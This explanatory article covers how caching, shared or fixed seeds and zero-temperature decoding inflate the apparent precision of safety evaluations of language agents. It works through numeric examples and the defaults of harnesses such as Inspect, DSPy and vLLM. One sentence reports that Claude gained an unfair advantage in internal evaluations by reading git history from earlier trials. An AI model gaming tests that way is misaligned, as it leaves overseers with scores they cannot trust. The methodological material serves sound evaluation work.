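# How caching and fixed sampling distort safety evaluations of stochastic language agents

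## What a safety evaluation of a language agent measures

A language agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as an email client or a database, and reading their results. A safety evaluation puts the agent into test situations and counts how often it does something harmful, such as leaking a password, deleting files outside its task, or sabotaging the research it should be helping with. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations, and the results support claims such as "this agent fails in fewer than one case in a hundred".

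An agent can behave safely in one trial of a test situation and unsafely in the next. A safety evaluation therefore estimates a probability, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of independent trials. New trials take time and money, so evaluation software often reuses earlier results. It may return a stored answer to a repeated request, start every run from the same random seed, or replay a recording. Any of these can produce a log that lists five hundred trials when only one hundred were independent.

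In a joint exercise of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or booking a flight, and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. They wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and phrased them as facts where they could ("No API keys were disclosed in any email"). For some criteria, a second language model read the record of the agent's steps and judged whether the criterion was met. A criterion about an email counted as not applicable if the agent never sent that email, since failing before the risky step does not show that an agent is safe.

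A scenario consists of a task, its starting state and its scoring rule. A rollout is one complete run of the agent on a scenario, and the harness is the software that runs the agent and records the results. Other names are common. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a scenario a "task" and a rollout a "trial". It also distinguishes the record of a rollout from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

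### How a rollout arises

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this step sampling. The software then adds the token to the text, and the model repeats the computation. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token.

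An agent wraps this process in a loop. In the version that Baek and colleagues used, the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it finishes the task or hits a resource limit. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the whole rollout as a chain:

C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, …, G_K, R_K

C₁ is the opening context (the instructions and the user's request), each G is text that the model generates, and each R is what the environment returns. Every G depends on everything to its left. If two rollouts differ in a single token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. The two rollouts may eventually call different tools, and from then on the model works from different information in each.

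Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 rollouts of coding agents and traced how two of them diverged. Both rollouts ran at temperature zero, and the task was to add a method to a component of Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent then searched one file and found the right place to work, but inserted its patch at the wrong position and broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Temperature zero should have prevented the split, but small numerical differences in servers' arithmetic can still change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen. Rollouts diverge sooner at ordinary temperatures. For one of the agents, the median split came at the fifth token,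 about half a percent of the way through.

Those tests measured coding skill, so they don't show how much safety outcomes vary. But the mechanism is the same whatever the scoring rule measures.

Besides sampling, chance also comes from slow or failing external services, the harness's rules for retries and timeouts, and scoring functions that rely on approximate matching, according to Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. In the Korean and Singaporean exercise, a language model also played the user, so the user's side of the conversation could vary too.

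### The failure rate and its estimate

The failure rate of a scenario is the probability that a rollout ends in the unsafe behaviour under test, for a given model, temperature, set of tools and set of limits. Computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible unsafe rollout. There are far too many to list, so evaluators sample rollouts and use the fraction that are unsafe as an estimate.

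Suppose an agent has to forward a sales report. The model gives probability 0.8 to wording that leads it to strip out the customers' names and 0.2 to wording that leads it to attach the full file. If nothing else affects the outcome, the failure rate is 0.2. A single rollout cannot show this, because the observed rate with one sample is either 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out for single prompts. Three samples do not help much, since three independent rollouts would all be clean with probability 0.8³, or 51%. In that paper's shallow phase, with three samples per prompt, every model had strong safety scores, and several models showed no failures on a large majority of prompts. The benchmark *BLINDSPOT* (2026) repeats long tool-using scenarios under attack, and for every model tested, further runs exposed failures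 in scenarios that had looked safe.

For n scenarios with failure rates p₁ to pₙ, the average failure rate is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. If every scenario has the same number of rollouts, the share of all rollouts that failed is an estimate of this average.

The standard error of an estimated failure rate is its typical distance from the true rate. It is the square root of the estimate's variance, where variance is a quantity's average squared distance from its mean. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the leaky scenario and zero for a scenario that always or never fails. The average of k independent rollouts has variance p(1 − p)/k, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With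 20 failures in 100 independent rollouts of one scenario, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval runs from about 12% to 28%.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If 100 people ran the same experiment independently, about 95 of their intervals would contain the true value (Law, 2023, *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*). Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

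This recipe doesn't work for a clean result, meaning one with no observed failures, so clean results need a different bound. The estimate and its standard error are then both 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, which would wrongly imply that even ten clean rollouts prove the agent safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that justifies the 1.96, with fewer than a few hundred data points.

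All of this arithmetic requires independent rollouts, meaning that once the scenario and settings are fixed, knowing the outcome of one rollout does not help predict the outcome of another. Two independent rollouts of the leaky scenario both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, but if one is a copy of the other, both fail with probability 20%. The formula divides by k because independent errors partly cancel. Copies of one error do not cancel, so the average of k copies has variance p(1 − p), the same as a single rollout. Miller makes the same point about groups of related questions, where a group with perfectly correlated scores counts as one observation.

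Using a formula for independent data on related observations can make a confidence interval unreliable. Law simulated a queue in which the true average time in the system was 9 minutes. Customers who arrive one after another have similar waits, so their times are not independent. Law applied the formula for independent data to the customers in a single long run and repeated the experiment 500 times. Only 36 of the 500 intervals contained the true average, although each was supposed to be 95% reliable.

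Fresh sampling does not guarantee that trials are independent either. Anthropic reports that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier trials. Trials are also not independent if they fail because the memory they share runs out.

### Three things called "running it again"

An engineer who says "I ran it five times" may have done any of three things.

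One kind of repetition is exact repetition, in which the computer runs the same computation on the same inputs, including the same random numbers. The result should be identical, and if it differs, something in the set-up is uncontrolled. Researchers use exact repetition to check published figures and find bugs.

A harness can also replay a recording instead of running the model. It fetches text that the model wrote earlier and passes it on, which is useful for testing a new scoring rule on old behaviour.

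An independent rollout keeps the scenario, starting state and settings the same but redraws everything random. It is the only one of the three kinds of repeat that adds an observation of the agent. All three can look alike in the harness's log, however, as five rows for the scenario, each with a verdict.

People who simulate factories and queues met this problem long before language agents existed. Their programs draw random arrival times and breakdowns from a pseudo-random generator, and a number called the seed fixes the whole sequence of draws. Kelton (1996), in *Statistical Issues in Simulation*, told practitioners to regard a complete run, however long, as "a sample of size one". Under Law's definition, independent replications use different random numbers in each run, start from the same initial conditions, and reset their counters to zero. According to ProModel's *Step 4*, a manual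 page for a simulation package, running the model again reproduces the same sample, and each replication needs a different starting seed to give an independent one. This is easy to overlook in the network simulator ns-3, which uses a fixed seed and run number by default, according to its *Seeding and independent replications*, so a user who just launches it ten times should expect the same result each time.

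A run with one seed is one observation, however often someone repeats it. Law simulated a motor vehicle office with five clerks. Customers waited 10.37 minutes on average on the first simulated day and 2.17 on the second. From 25 independent days, Law estimated a mean of 5.68 minutes, with a 95% interval from 4.58 to 6.79. An analyst who ran the first day 25 times with the same seed would get 10.37 every time. The calculated variance would be zero and the interval would have no width, so the analyst would mistake a figure nearly twice Law's estimate for a precise one.

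Language agents complicate the rule slightly. The user of a simulation program fully controls its random numbers, but a model on a shared server may not repeat its output exactly even under fixed settings. Repeated runs can then fall somewhere between identical copies and independent samples, and an evaluator cannot tell where from the log alone.

### One hundred scenarios, five passes

A small invented example makes the effect of mistaken repetition easy to calculate. An evaluation has 100 scenarios. The agent never fails in 90 of them and fails with probability 0.2 in the other 10, independently on each rollout, so its average failure rate is 2%.

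One pass through the list, with one rollout per scenario, is clean only if all 10 risky scenarios go well. The probability of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Suppose the evaluators make five passes to get firmer evidence, but a response cache (a store that answers a repeated request with the text generated the first time) serves passes two to five. If the first pass is clean, so are the rest. The probability of a clean result is still about 11%, but the evaluators would now report "500 rollouts, no failures". If those rollouts were independent, they would suggest a failure rate below about 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate of 2%. Counted correctly as 100 rollouts, the same data would support a bound of only about 3%, which the true rate does fall below.

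Five independent passes contain 50 risky rollouts, and the probability that all 50 succeed is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. On average, 10 rollouts fail. Each risky scenario has a 67% chance of failing at least once, compared with 20% in a single pass, so the evaluators also learn much more about which scenarios can fail.

Caching repeats the first pass's result and hides how much it depended on chance, but it does not lower the estimate on average. If the first pass had produced four failures, which is also unlucky, the five cached passes would show 20 in 500, a rate of 4% with an interval from about 2.3% to 5.7%, this time entirely above the true 2%. The table gives the standard error for these 100 scenarios and how often the usual 95% interval, calculated from the reported number of rollouts, contains the true rate.

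| | Rollouts reported | Rollouts actually drawn | Chance of a clean result | True standard error | Intervals containing 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 100 | 100 | 11% | 1.3 points | 89% |
| Five passes, four from a cache | 500 | 100 | 11% | 1.3 points | 50% |
| Five independent passes | 500 | 500 | 0.0014% | 0.6 points | 95% |

For the single pass, nearly all the misses come from passes with no failures, where the interval has zero width. With the cache, the interval misses unless the first pass has two or three failures.

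How much caching distorts the evaluation depends on how the 2% failure rate is spread across scenarios. If two scenarios always failed and the other 98 never did, one pass would find both, and repeating it from a cache would lose nothing because outcomes would not vary between runs. Reused results are more misleading the more outcomes vary within a scenario, and an evaluator cannot see that variation after one rollout of each.

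The uncertainty in the 2% also depends on whether it describes only these 100 scenarios or the larger class they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The standard errors in the table apply to the fixed list. If the 100 scenarios are instead a random sample from a large class in which one in ten is risky, the choice of scenarios adds further error. Miller's formulas then give a standard error of 1.4 points after one pass and 0.8 after five independent passes. Reducing it below 0.6 points requires new scenarios, however many passes are run.

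## Stored model responses in repeated runs

A response cache sits between the harness and the model and stores the model's answers. It computes a key for each request, a short string based on parts of the request such as the model's name, the messages so far and the temperature. If the cache has no entry under that key, it sends the request to the model and saves the answer. If there is an entry (a "hit"), the cache returns the saved text without calling the model.

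A cache hit therefore skips sampling. If the temperature is part of the cache key, it only affects which stored response is returned. The cloud company CoreWeave offers such a cache in a proxy server that forwards requests to model providers. The company warns in its documentation that a hit replays the earlier response byte for byte, even at a nonzero temperature.

Caches usually store one answer per prompt. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) cites the popular LangChain framework as an example and notes that such a cache removes variation some programs need.

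### Prompt caches still leave the answer to chance

Model providers also use a different kind of cache, called a prompt cache, which stores the model's computation on the start of an input so that the server can reuse it. An agent's request at step ten contains everything from the first nine steps, and processing all of it again would be slow and expensive. The server still samples every new token.

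*One Token Is Enough* (2026) sent identical prompts to models many times to identify each model by the spread of its answers. Prompt caches served part of the input in 13.4% of requests. The paper nevertheless treats the repeats as independent draws, because reusing the computation for that input changes a request's cost and speed but not the probabilities of the possible answers.

Usage logs can make it hard to tell whether a run reused stored answers or only cached prompts. *Caching*, a manual page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) evaluation framework, includes a sample usage report of 13,684 tokens, of which 11,442 are "cache reads". These are all input tokens, and the model generated all 509 output tokens afresh. At the Anthropic rates on that page (reads about 90% cheaper than ordinary input, writes about 25% more expensive), the prompt cache cuts the input cost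 to roughly a quarter without reusing any answers. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, also uses "cache" for storing prepared prompts. According to its *CLI Reference*, `--cache_requests` stores only these prompts, while `--use_cache` stores answers.

Prompt caching can still change an agent's behavior, because reused and fresh computations can round numbers slightly differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that agents took a different path in most episodes in several of the configurations it tested. A different path does not necessarily lead to a different score, and the paper does not equate the two. It recommends reporting the serving software and its version, the format of the model's weights, and whether prompt caching was on. These details, like temperature, are among the settings under which a failure rate holds.

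### How a hit spreads through a rollout

A response cache handles one request at a time, yet it can reproduce an entire rollout. For the agent that has to forward a sales report, the first request contains only the instructions and the user's message, which are the same in every rollout. If the cache has a response to that request, the agent repeats the action it took last time, such as searching the mailbox. The harness runs the search. If the mailbox has not changed, the search returns the same messages, so the agent's next request also matches a stored one. This repeats at every step until the agent finishes.

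A single changed character in a tool result gives the next request a new cache key, so the model samples a new answer. This happens if the search prints the time at which it ran or gives each message a random identifier. All later requests contain the new text, so they miss the cache as well. The rollouts are therefore identical until that tool result and differ afterwards. If the instructions contain the current time to the second, the rollouts differ from the start. Removing the time from the instructions can therefore turn independent rollouts into copies, even though the edit looks harmless.

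Partly shared rollouts are harder to spot than full copies. Suppose an agent begins by opening either a summary folder or the full customer folder, each with probability 0.5. It leaks with probability 0.4 after opening the customer folder and never after opening the summary, so its overall failure rate is 0.2. The probability that five independent rollouts all finish without a leak is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a cache fixes the choice of folder and the model samples everything afterwards, that probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or 54%. If all five are copies of one rollout, it is 80%. When only the folder choice is cached, the five transcripts differ, so an evaluator who only checks for duplicates would accept them as independent. How much precision the extra rollouts add depends on how strongly their outcomes are correlated.

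CoreWeave's proxy does not merge identical requests that arrive together, so it sends each one to the provider until it has stored an answer. Five rollouts launched at the same moment could begin with five separately sampled actions, while five launched one after another would all begin with the same action. An evaluator could therefore change the number of independent observations just by changing how many rollouts run in parallel.

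So far the harness has executed every tool call, even when the model's text came from the cache. Agno's *Response Caching* says that in Agno, a framework for building agents, a cache hit returns the stored response before any tool runs, and it advises against caching tool calls with side effects. This could hide a failure. If the agent emailed the customer file in its first rollout and the harness then emptied the outbox, a cached second rollout would send nothing. A scoring rule that inspects the outbox would record one failure and one clean rollout, although both reflect the same decision by the model.

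### What goes into the key

The contents of the cache key and the rules for which requests bypass the cache determine whether a repeated request gets a fresh answer. Harnesses and agent frameworks differ widely on both. LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class* contains that program's caching code, and lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes two caches in a similar program for models that also handle images. DSPy is a library for writing programs that call language models.

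| Cache | On by default | Temperature in the key | Fresh answer for a repeat at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's Inspect | No | Yes | Yes in a new epoch, but not if a later evaluation reuses the epoch number |
| LM Evaluation Harness | No | Yes | Only if the request sets `do_sample` |
| lmms-eval, current cache | No | Yes | Yes |
| lmms-eval, older JSONL cache | No | No | No |
| DSPy | Yes | Yes | Only with a new `rollout_id` |
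| Agno | No | No | No |
| CoreWeave's proxy | No | Yes | Only if another field in the key changes |

An epoch in Inspect is one pass through the scenarios. The cache key contains the epoch number, the model name and address, the messages, the generation settings and the tools, so five epochs get separate answers to the same opening request. But a new evaluation numbers its epochs from one again, and stored answers last a week by default. If an evaluator runs five epochs of 100 scenarios on Monday and runs the same command on Thursday, each Thursday epoch can match the Monday epoch with the same number. The evaluator then has 1,000 rollouts on file but only 500 independent ones. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch number from the key, so even epochs within a single evaluation can share answers.

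The epoch number does not distinguish identical requests within one pass either. Some agents sample several candidate actions from the same context and choose the best. With the documented cache key, such an agent could request three candidates in turn and receive the same one three times, in which case the cache would change the agent's behaviour as well as the count of rollouts.

Other programs skip the cache when a request involves sampling, which works only if they detect the sampling. The LM Evaluation Harness checks a single setting, `do_sample`. If it is true, the harness bypasses the cache and logs a warning, because repeated samples would otherwise be identical, according to a comment in the code. The current code misses requests that set only a temperature. Users can easily make this mistake, since the examples in the command reference set a temperature of 0.8 without `do_sample`.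 The code in LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points* reminds the user to add `do_sample=True` but does not add it, so the harness still caches these responses unless the task's own settings supply it. Whether the model samples depends on the backend, the module that communicates with it. The example backend in LM Evaluation Harness' *API Model Backend* sends the temperature and ignores `do_sample`, so the model samples an answer and the harness caches it.

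A quick test might not reveal the problem, because an evaluator who checks only the first run would find variation. The harness looks up every request in a batch before it generates anything, so five repeats sent together to an empty cache all miss and get fresh answers. The harness then stores the five answers under the same key, each overwriting the one before. On the next run, all five repeats return the last answer stored.

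The current lmms-eval cache excludes a wider range of requests, skipping any with a temperature above zero, with `do_sample` set, or for more than one answer. A request that leaves the temperature unset would still count as deterministic under this rule, although some servers sample by default. Requests at temperature zero also qualify for caching, but Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents diverged even at that setting, so a cache can hide some real variation there too.

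Leaving a setting out of the key causes a different error. The older lmms-eval cache, which some of its model connections use, has a folder for each model and set of tasks, and identifies answers within it by task and document number. If an evaluator runs the test at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, the second run returns the first run's answers, so temperature would appear to have no effect on safety. Agno also leaves temperature out of its key and tells users to keep model settings fixed.

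Agno's cache key records whether an agent has any tools, but not which ones. An evaluator might test an agent with tools for reading email, then add a tool for deleting email to see whether the agent misuses it. If the messages to the model are the same, both tests have the same key. The second test would then return responses from the first, when the agent could not delete anything, and the evaluator would record no misuse without having tested for it.

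Most of these caches are off by default, but DSPy's is on, so an evaluator who builds an agent with the library may be caching responses without having chosen to. DSPy's *Language Models* states that, by default, the same call gives the same outputs. In a demonstration from the library's documentation, a question took 4.4 seconds the first time and half a millisecond the second. The evaluation platform AI GO! reuses the results of whole tasks by default, according to LatticeFlow's *Caching*. Its `update` policy ignores the old results and stores new ones.

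### Answers from an older model

A cached answer can also come from the wrong model. Many model names are aliases that providers redirect to newer versions. Inspect's cache key contains the name the user typed, so the cache can still return the old version's answers after an update. UK AISI recommends using a name with an explicit version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 instead of gpt-5.5. Inspect's one-week expiry limit helps, but users can remove it, and Agno's entries do not expire unless the user sets a limit.

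Other keys leave out the model. The LM Evaluation Harness computes its key from the request's type and arguments, and stores the answers in a file the user names. Someone who tests a second model with the same file gets the first model's answers wherever the requests match. DSPy lets users write their own keys, and its tutorial builds one from the messages alone. With that key, a question to GPT-4.1 mini returns the stored answer from GPT-4o mini.

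Because of this error, an evaluator checking whether an update made an agent more dangerous might compare the old version with itself and find no change. A rollout can also mix the two versions. If a timestamp causes a cache miss at step four, the old version has chosen the first three actions and the new version chooses the rest, so the rollout is not a sample of either version's behaviour.

### Cached verdicts

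When a language model judges the rollouts, its verdicts can vary too. To measure this, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) generated a set of answers once, stored them, and ran the judges on them repeatedly. Even the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 varied between runs, at a rate of 0.13%. The experiment did not prevent the judges' responses from being cached. Since some verdicts changed, a cache cannot have supplied all of them, but it may have supplied a few. Caching would only have hidden changes, so the paper presents its figures as lower bounds.

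If all of a judge's repeat verdicts come from a cache, they will be identical, however unreliable the judge is. Caching can also link the verdicts on different rollouts. Suppose the judge reads only the agent's closing message and 20 rollouts that leaked the customer file all end with "The report is on its way". The judge wrongly passes such a message one time in ten. Twenty fresh verdicts would miss about two of the leaks. A single cached verdict, reused for all 20 rollouts, has a 10% chance of missing every leak and otherwise catches them all. The expected number of missed leaks is two either way, but with the cache the errors no longer average out. A judge that reads the full transcript is less exposed to this problem, because independent rollouts produce different transcripts and therefore different cache keys.

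The opposite combination, copied rollouts with fresh verdicts, is also misleading. A judge might pass four copies of an ambiguous rollout and fail the fifth. The agent would appear to fail 20% of the time, even though all the variation came from the judge.

### Using a cache without counting answers twice

Stored responses are useful when each one counts as a single observation. UK AISI suggests caching for work on a scoring rule, which doesn't require new model behaviour. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also kept the judged answers fixed, to isolate the judge's variation. CoreWeave lists retries, regression tests and development loops among the uses of its proxy. A test of whether a code change broke the harness is easier to interpret if the model's text stays the same.

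Stored responses are also useful for recovering from a crash. If a harness fails at rollout 312 of 500, it can read the first 311 from storage without any statistical loss, since each still enters the estimate once. lmms-eval writes each response to a log before adding it to the database to protect against crashes, but it never reuses sampled responses from the cache, so after a crash at temperature 1 the model has to generate them again.

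Putting a replicate number in the cache key avoids this trade-off. Rollout 7 of a scenario can then recover its own answers after a crash, but not those of rollout 6. Inspect's epoch number works this way within an evaluation. In DSPy, a new `rollout_id` combined with a nonzero temperature produces a fresh answer and stores it. DSPy's routine for choosing the best of several attempts uses different identifiers for the same reason.

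The number has to be unique across evaluations, or Thursday's rollouts will again repeat Monday's. In Inspect, an evaluator can add a named scope to the key, such as the date of the run. CoreWeave's proxy includes most custom metadata in the key but ignores the conversation identifier and any metadata whose name begins with "forge." or "wandb.", so giving each rollout a new conversation identifier has no effect.

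Numbering each rollout does not help when an agent needs several different answers to the same request within one rollout. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* considers storing a sequence of independent answers for each prompt and replaying it on every run. This preserves variety but wastes calls, because parts of a program that could safely share an answer each request their own. The paper's alternative, Mnimi, has the programmer mark each reference to a model as Repeatable or Independent. A Repeatable reference returns the same answer to the same query, and an Independent one returns a new answer each time. An agent could then draw three separate candidate actions while its other components reuse stored answers.

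If evaluators cannot control the key, they can add a random string to each prompt, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* proposes for its judges. This works even against a cache they don't know about, but the model reads the string, so each rollout has a slightly different input. The string should go near the end of the prompt so that the provider's prompt cache can still reuse the text before it.

Evaluators should log the cache hits in each rollout and the step of the first miss, because an overall hit rate can be low even when all the rollouts start the same way. If every rollout makes 30 requests and only the first three hit, the rate is 10%, but all the rollouts begin with the same three responses. CoreWeave's proxy marks each request in its records as a hit or a miss. Its token totals include replayed answers, so a normal total doesn't show that the answers were freshly sampled. The LM Evaluation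 Harness prints how many answers came from the cache, but the only cache information in the settings it saves with the results is the location of the cache file.

Response times can help detect caching where no such records exist. A model that strongly favours one answer may repeat it at temperature 1 without any caching, so *One Token Is Enough* looked for identical answers that also arrived unusually fast. Of 2,040 cases in which every repeat at temperature 1 gave the same answer, only 14 had a median response time below half the model's typical time. None of the 14 was close to the near-instant speed of a cached reply, so the paper found no sign of response caching. That test used one-token answers. For agents, matching text is stronger evidence, because two long rollouts at an ordinary temperature will rarely match word for word unless one is a copy.

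## Fixed seeds and zero temperature

A fixed seed can produce duplicate rollouts without any cache. The model computes every answer from scratch, so response times look normal, but the software picks the tokens with the same random numbers as before.

The software can pick a token by laying the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and taking the token whose stretch contains the next number from the pseudo-random generator. Suppose the agent that has to forward a sales report is choosing between a safe wording, which has probability 0.8 and covers the line from 0 to 0.8, and a leaky wording, which covers the rest. The agent strips out the customers' names if the next number is 0.37 and attaches the full file if it is 0.91. The same seed always gives the same numbers in the same order, so the agent makes the same choice if the probabilities also stay the same.

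SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, gets the same effect in another way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that SGLang uses the seed to compute a noise value for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model gave it. The same input and seed always produce the same token.

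### Repeating, choosing and sharing a seed

Five runs of a scenario with seed 42 count as one observation if the tools also return the same results each time. That observation is still fair if the evaluator picked the seed before seeing any results. About 20% of seeds make the sales-report agent leak, so a seed picked this way has about a 20% chance of producing a leak.

Picking the seed after seeing the results biases the estimate. In the earlier example of 100 scenarios with an average failure rate of 2%, a single pass has an 11% chance of showing no failures. If an evaluator tries five seeds and reports the best pass, that chance rises to 43%, and the reported failure rate averages about 0.7%. This can happen unintentionally, for example when an engineer changes the seed while debugging, stops when a run looks sensible, and leaves that seed in the configuration file.

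Using one seed for every scenario is also common. The *Batch Invariance* manual page for vLLM, another popular program that runs language models, shows three different prompts run with seed 42. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used seeds 42 to 46 for each of 876 harmful prompts. Sharing a seed may make outcomes correlated. In the extreme case, the same random number would decide all ten risky scenarios in the example, so either all ten would fail or none would. The chance of a clean pass would rise from 11% to 80%. The estimate would still average 2%, but its standard error would rise from 1.3 to 4 percentage points.

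Real scenarios are unlikely to line up like that, because the decisive token comes at a different point in each and covers a different stretch of the line. The correlation may be negligible, but using a separate seed for each scenario would rule it out without extra compute.

Unlike a single prompt, an agent rollout contains many requests to the model, and a harness may attach the same seed to all of them. If the server restarts the random number sequence at every request, each of the agent's decisions uses the same opening numbers. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, each unsafe with probability 0.1. With fresh numbers for each decision, 65% of rollouts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) contain at least one unsafe act. If the same number decided all ten in the same way, only 10% would. Reusing the seed can therefore bias the measured failure rate, even if the seed was picked in advance. A harness can avoid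 this by computing each request's seed from the scenario's name, the rollout number and the step number.

### What happens when a vLLM script restarts

The current version of vLLM, V1, uses seed 0 unless the user supplies another. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, this keeps results consistent between runs even at temperatures above zero. But the same page also warns that vLLM does not guarantee reproducible results by default.

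Both statements can hold because the seed only fixes the random numbers. vLLM's scheduler groups requests into batches. If it groups them differently after a restart, a request can receive different random numbers, and the model's probabilities can also shift slightly. WoosukKwon (2025), the developer who proposed the new default, expected that the first few outputs could match across runs but that full consistency would need `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0`. This setting makes the scheduling repeatable when a script runs the model directly, but it does not help on a server that takes requests over a network.

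vLLM sets a default seed to keep its workers consistent, for reasons unrelated to evaluation. A large model may run on several processors at once, each with its own worker program, and some methods for speeding up generation need all the workers to pick the same token. Without a common seed, they picked different ones. The previous version, V0, had no default seed, and an older vLLM manual page describes different results on every run as expected above temperature zero. A script that used to produce new samples at each launch may therefore have started repeating old ones after an upgrade.

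Suppose a script starts vLLM with seed 0, runs each of 100 scenarios once and stops. An evaluator launches it five times and records 500 rollouts. If the scheduler forms the same batches each time, 400 of the rollouts are copies of the first 100. If it doesn't, the early outputs may match while the later ones diverge, and the effective number of rollouts is between 100 and 500.

The risk is greater on a computing cluster, where an evaluator might start 100 separate jobs that each run one rollout of the same scenario. Every rollout then draws from the start of the generator's sequence, where matches are most likely. Five passes within one session are safer because the generator continues from where the last pass stopped. Evaluators who need restarts can give each launch its own seed and log it.

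### Streams and substreams

People who write simulations also worry about overlap between seeds. Two seeds may start the generator at different points in the same long sequence, and if the points are close together, one run will reuse some of the other's numbers. *Random Variables*, in the manual for the network simulator ns-3, recommends keeping one seed and changing the run number.

The generator in ns-3 produces about 3.1 × 10⁵⁷ numbers before it repeats. The software divides this sequence into 1.8 × 10¹⁹ separate blocks, called streams, and each stream into 2.3 × 10¹⁵ substreams. Every random quantity in the simulation, such as the delay of a message, has its own stream. When the user changes the run number from 1 to 2, each quantity moves to the next substream of its stream, which contains none of the numbers used in run 1.

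With a generator of this size, language agent rollouts are far more likely to share random numbers because someone reused a seed than because their sequences overlapped by chance. If 1,000 rollouts each started at a random point in the sequence and used a million numbers, the chance of any overlap would be below 1 in 10⁴⁵.

For agents, separate streams have a more practical benefit, which is that the evaluator can redraw the model's choices while keeping the environment's random draws fixed, or the reverse. In many harnesses, chance affects the environment and the simulated user as well as the model. If they all draw from one stream, an agent that asks the user one extra question uses up extra random numbers and changes every later random event, even those unrelated to the question. With one stream for each source, the rollout number can serve the same purpose as ns-3's run number.

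### Zero temperature measures a different quantity

Generating text at temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, removes the random draw. Measuring the failure rate this way takes little compute and avoids sampling noise, but the result can be far from the failure rate at the temperature users will have.

The agent with ten decisions, each unsafe with probability 0.1, does something unsafe in 65% of rollouts at temperature 1. With greedy decoding it takes the safe option every time, so its measured failure rate is zero, and running more greedy rollouts cannot correct this. Greedy decoding can also overstate the failure rate. If an agent makes one decision and the unsafe option has probability 0.6, the measured failure rate is 100%. This can happen even when the agent is more likely to act safely than not. If one unsafe option has probability 0.4 and two safe options have probability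 0.3 each, greedy decoding still picks the unsafe option every time.

Greedy decoding can hide failures of unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular information. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that greedy tests wrongly suggested that unlearning had worked. When they sampled answers instead, they recovered most of the supposedly forgotten information. They report a similar gap for harmful output from models trained to be safe. *Leak@k* (2025) illustrates how this can happen. In its example, the first token of a sensitive answer is unlikely, so greedy decoding never selects it. Once that token is sampled, the model assigns much higher probability to the sensitive tokens that follow. According to the same paper, most unlearning evaluations still use greedy decoding because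 it is reproducible.

An experiment with a simulated delivery robot had the opposite result. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate an expert at steering through city streets, then tested it on 16 routes under two versions of the environment. When the agent sampled its actions at temperature 1, it reached its destination in 87.5% of episodes and averaged 5.3 collisions per episode. When it always took the most likely action, it reached its destination in 34.4% of episodes and averaged 7.2 collisions.

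The recordings explained much of the gap. At crossings with traffic signals, the model gave waiting only a slightly higher probability than walking. If waiting has probability 0.51 each time, a sampled agent sets off after about two decisions on average, while a greedy agent waits forever. Pedestrians kept moving while it waited and could walk into it. A preference that hardly matters in one decision can largely determine how a rollout goes when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

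Greedy decoding also affects measures of skill. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most of the tasks they tested.

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy answer agreed with the result of repeated greedy answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. One sample may be enough to learn what the model does at temperature zero, but not how often it would comply with a harmful request at temperature 1.

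### Why outputs still vary at zero temperature

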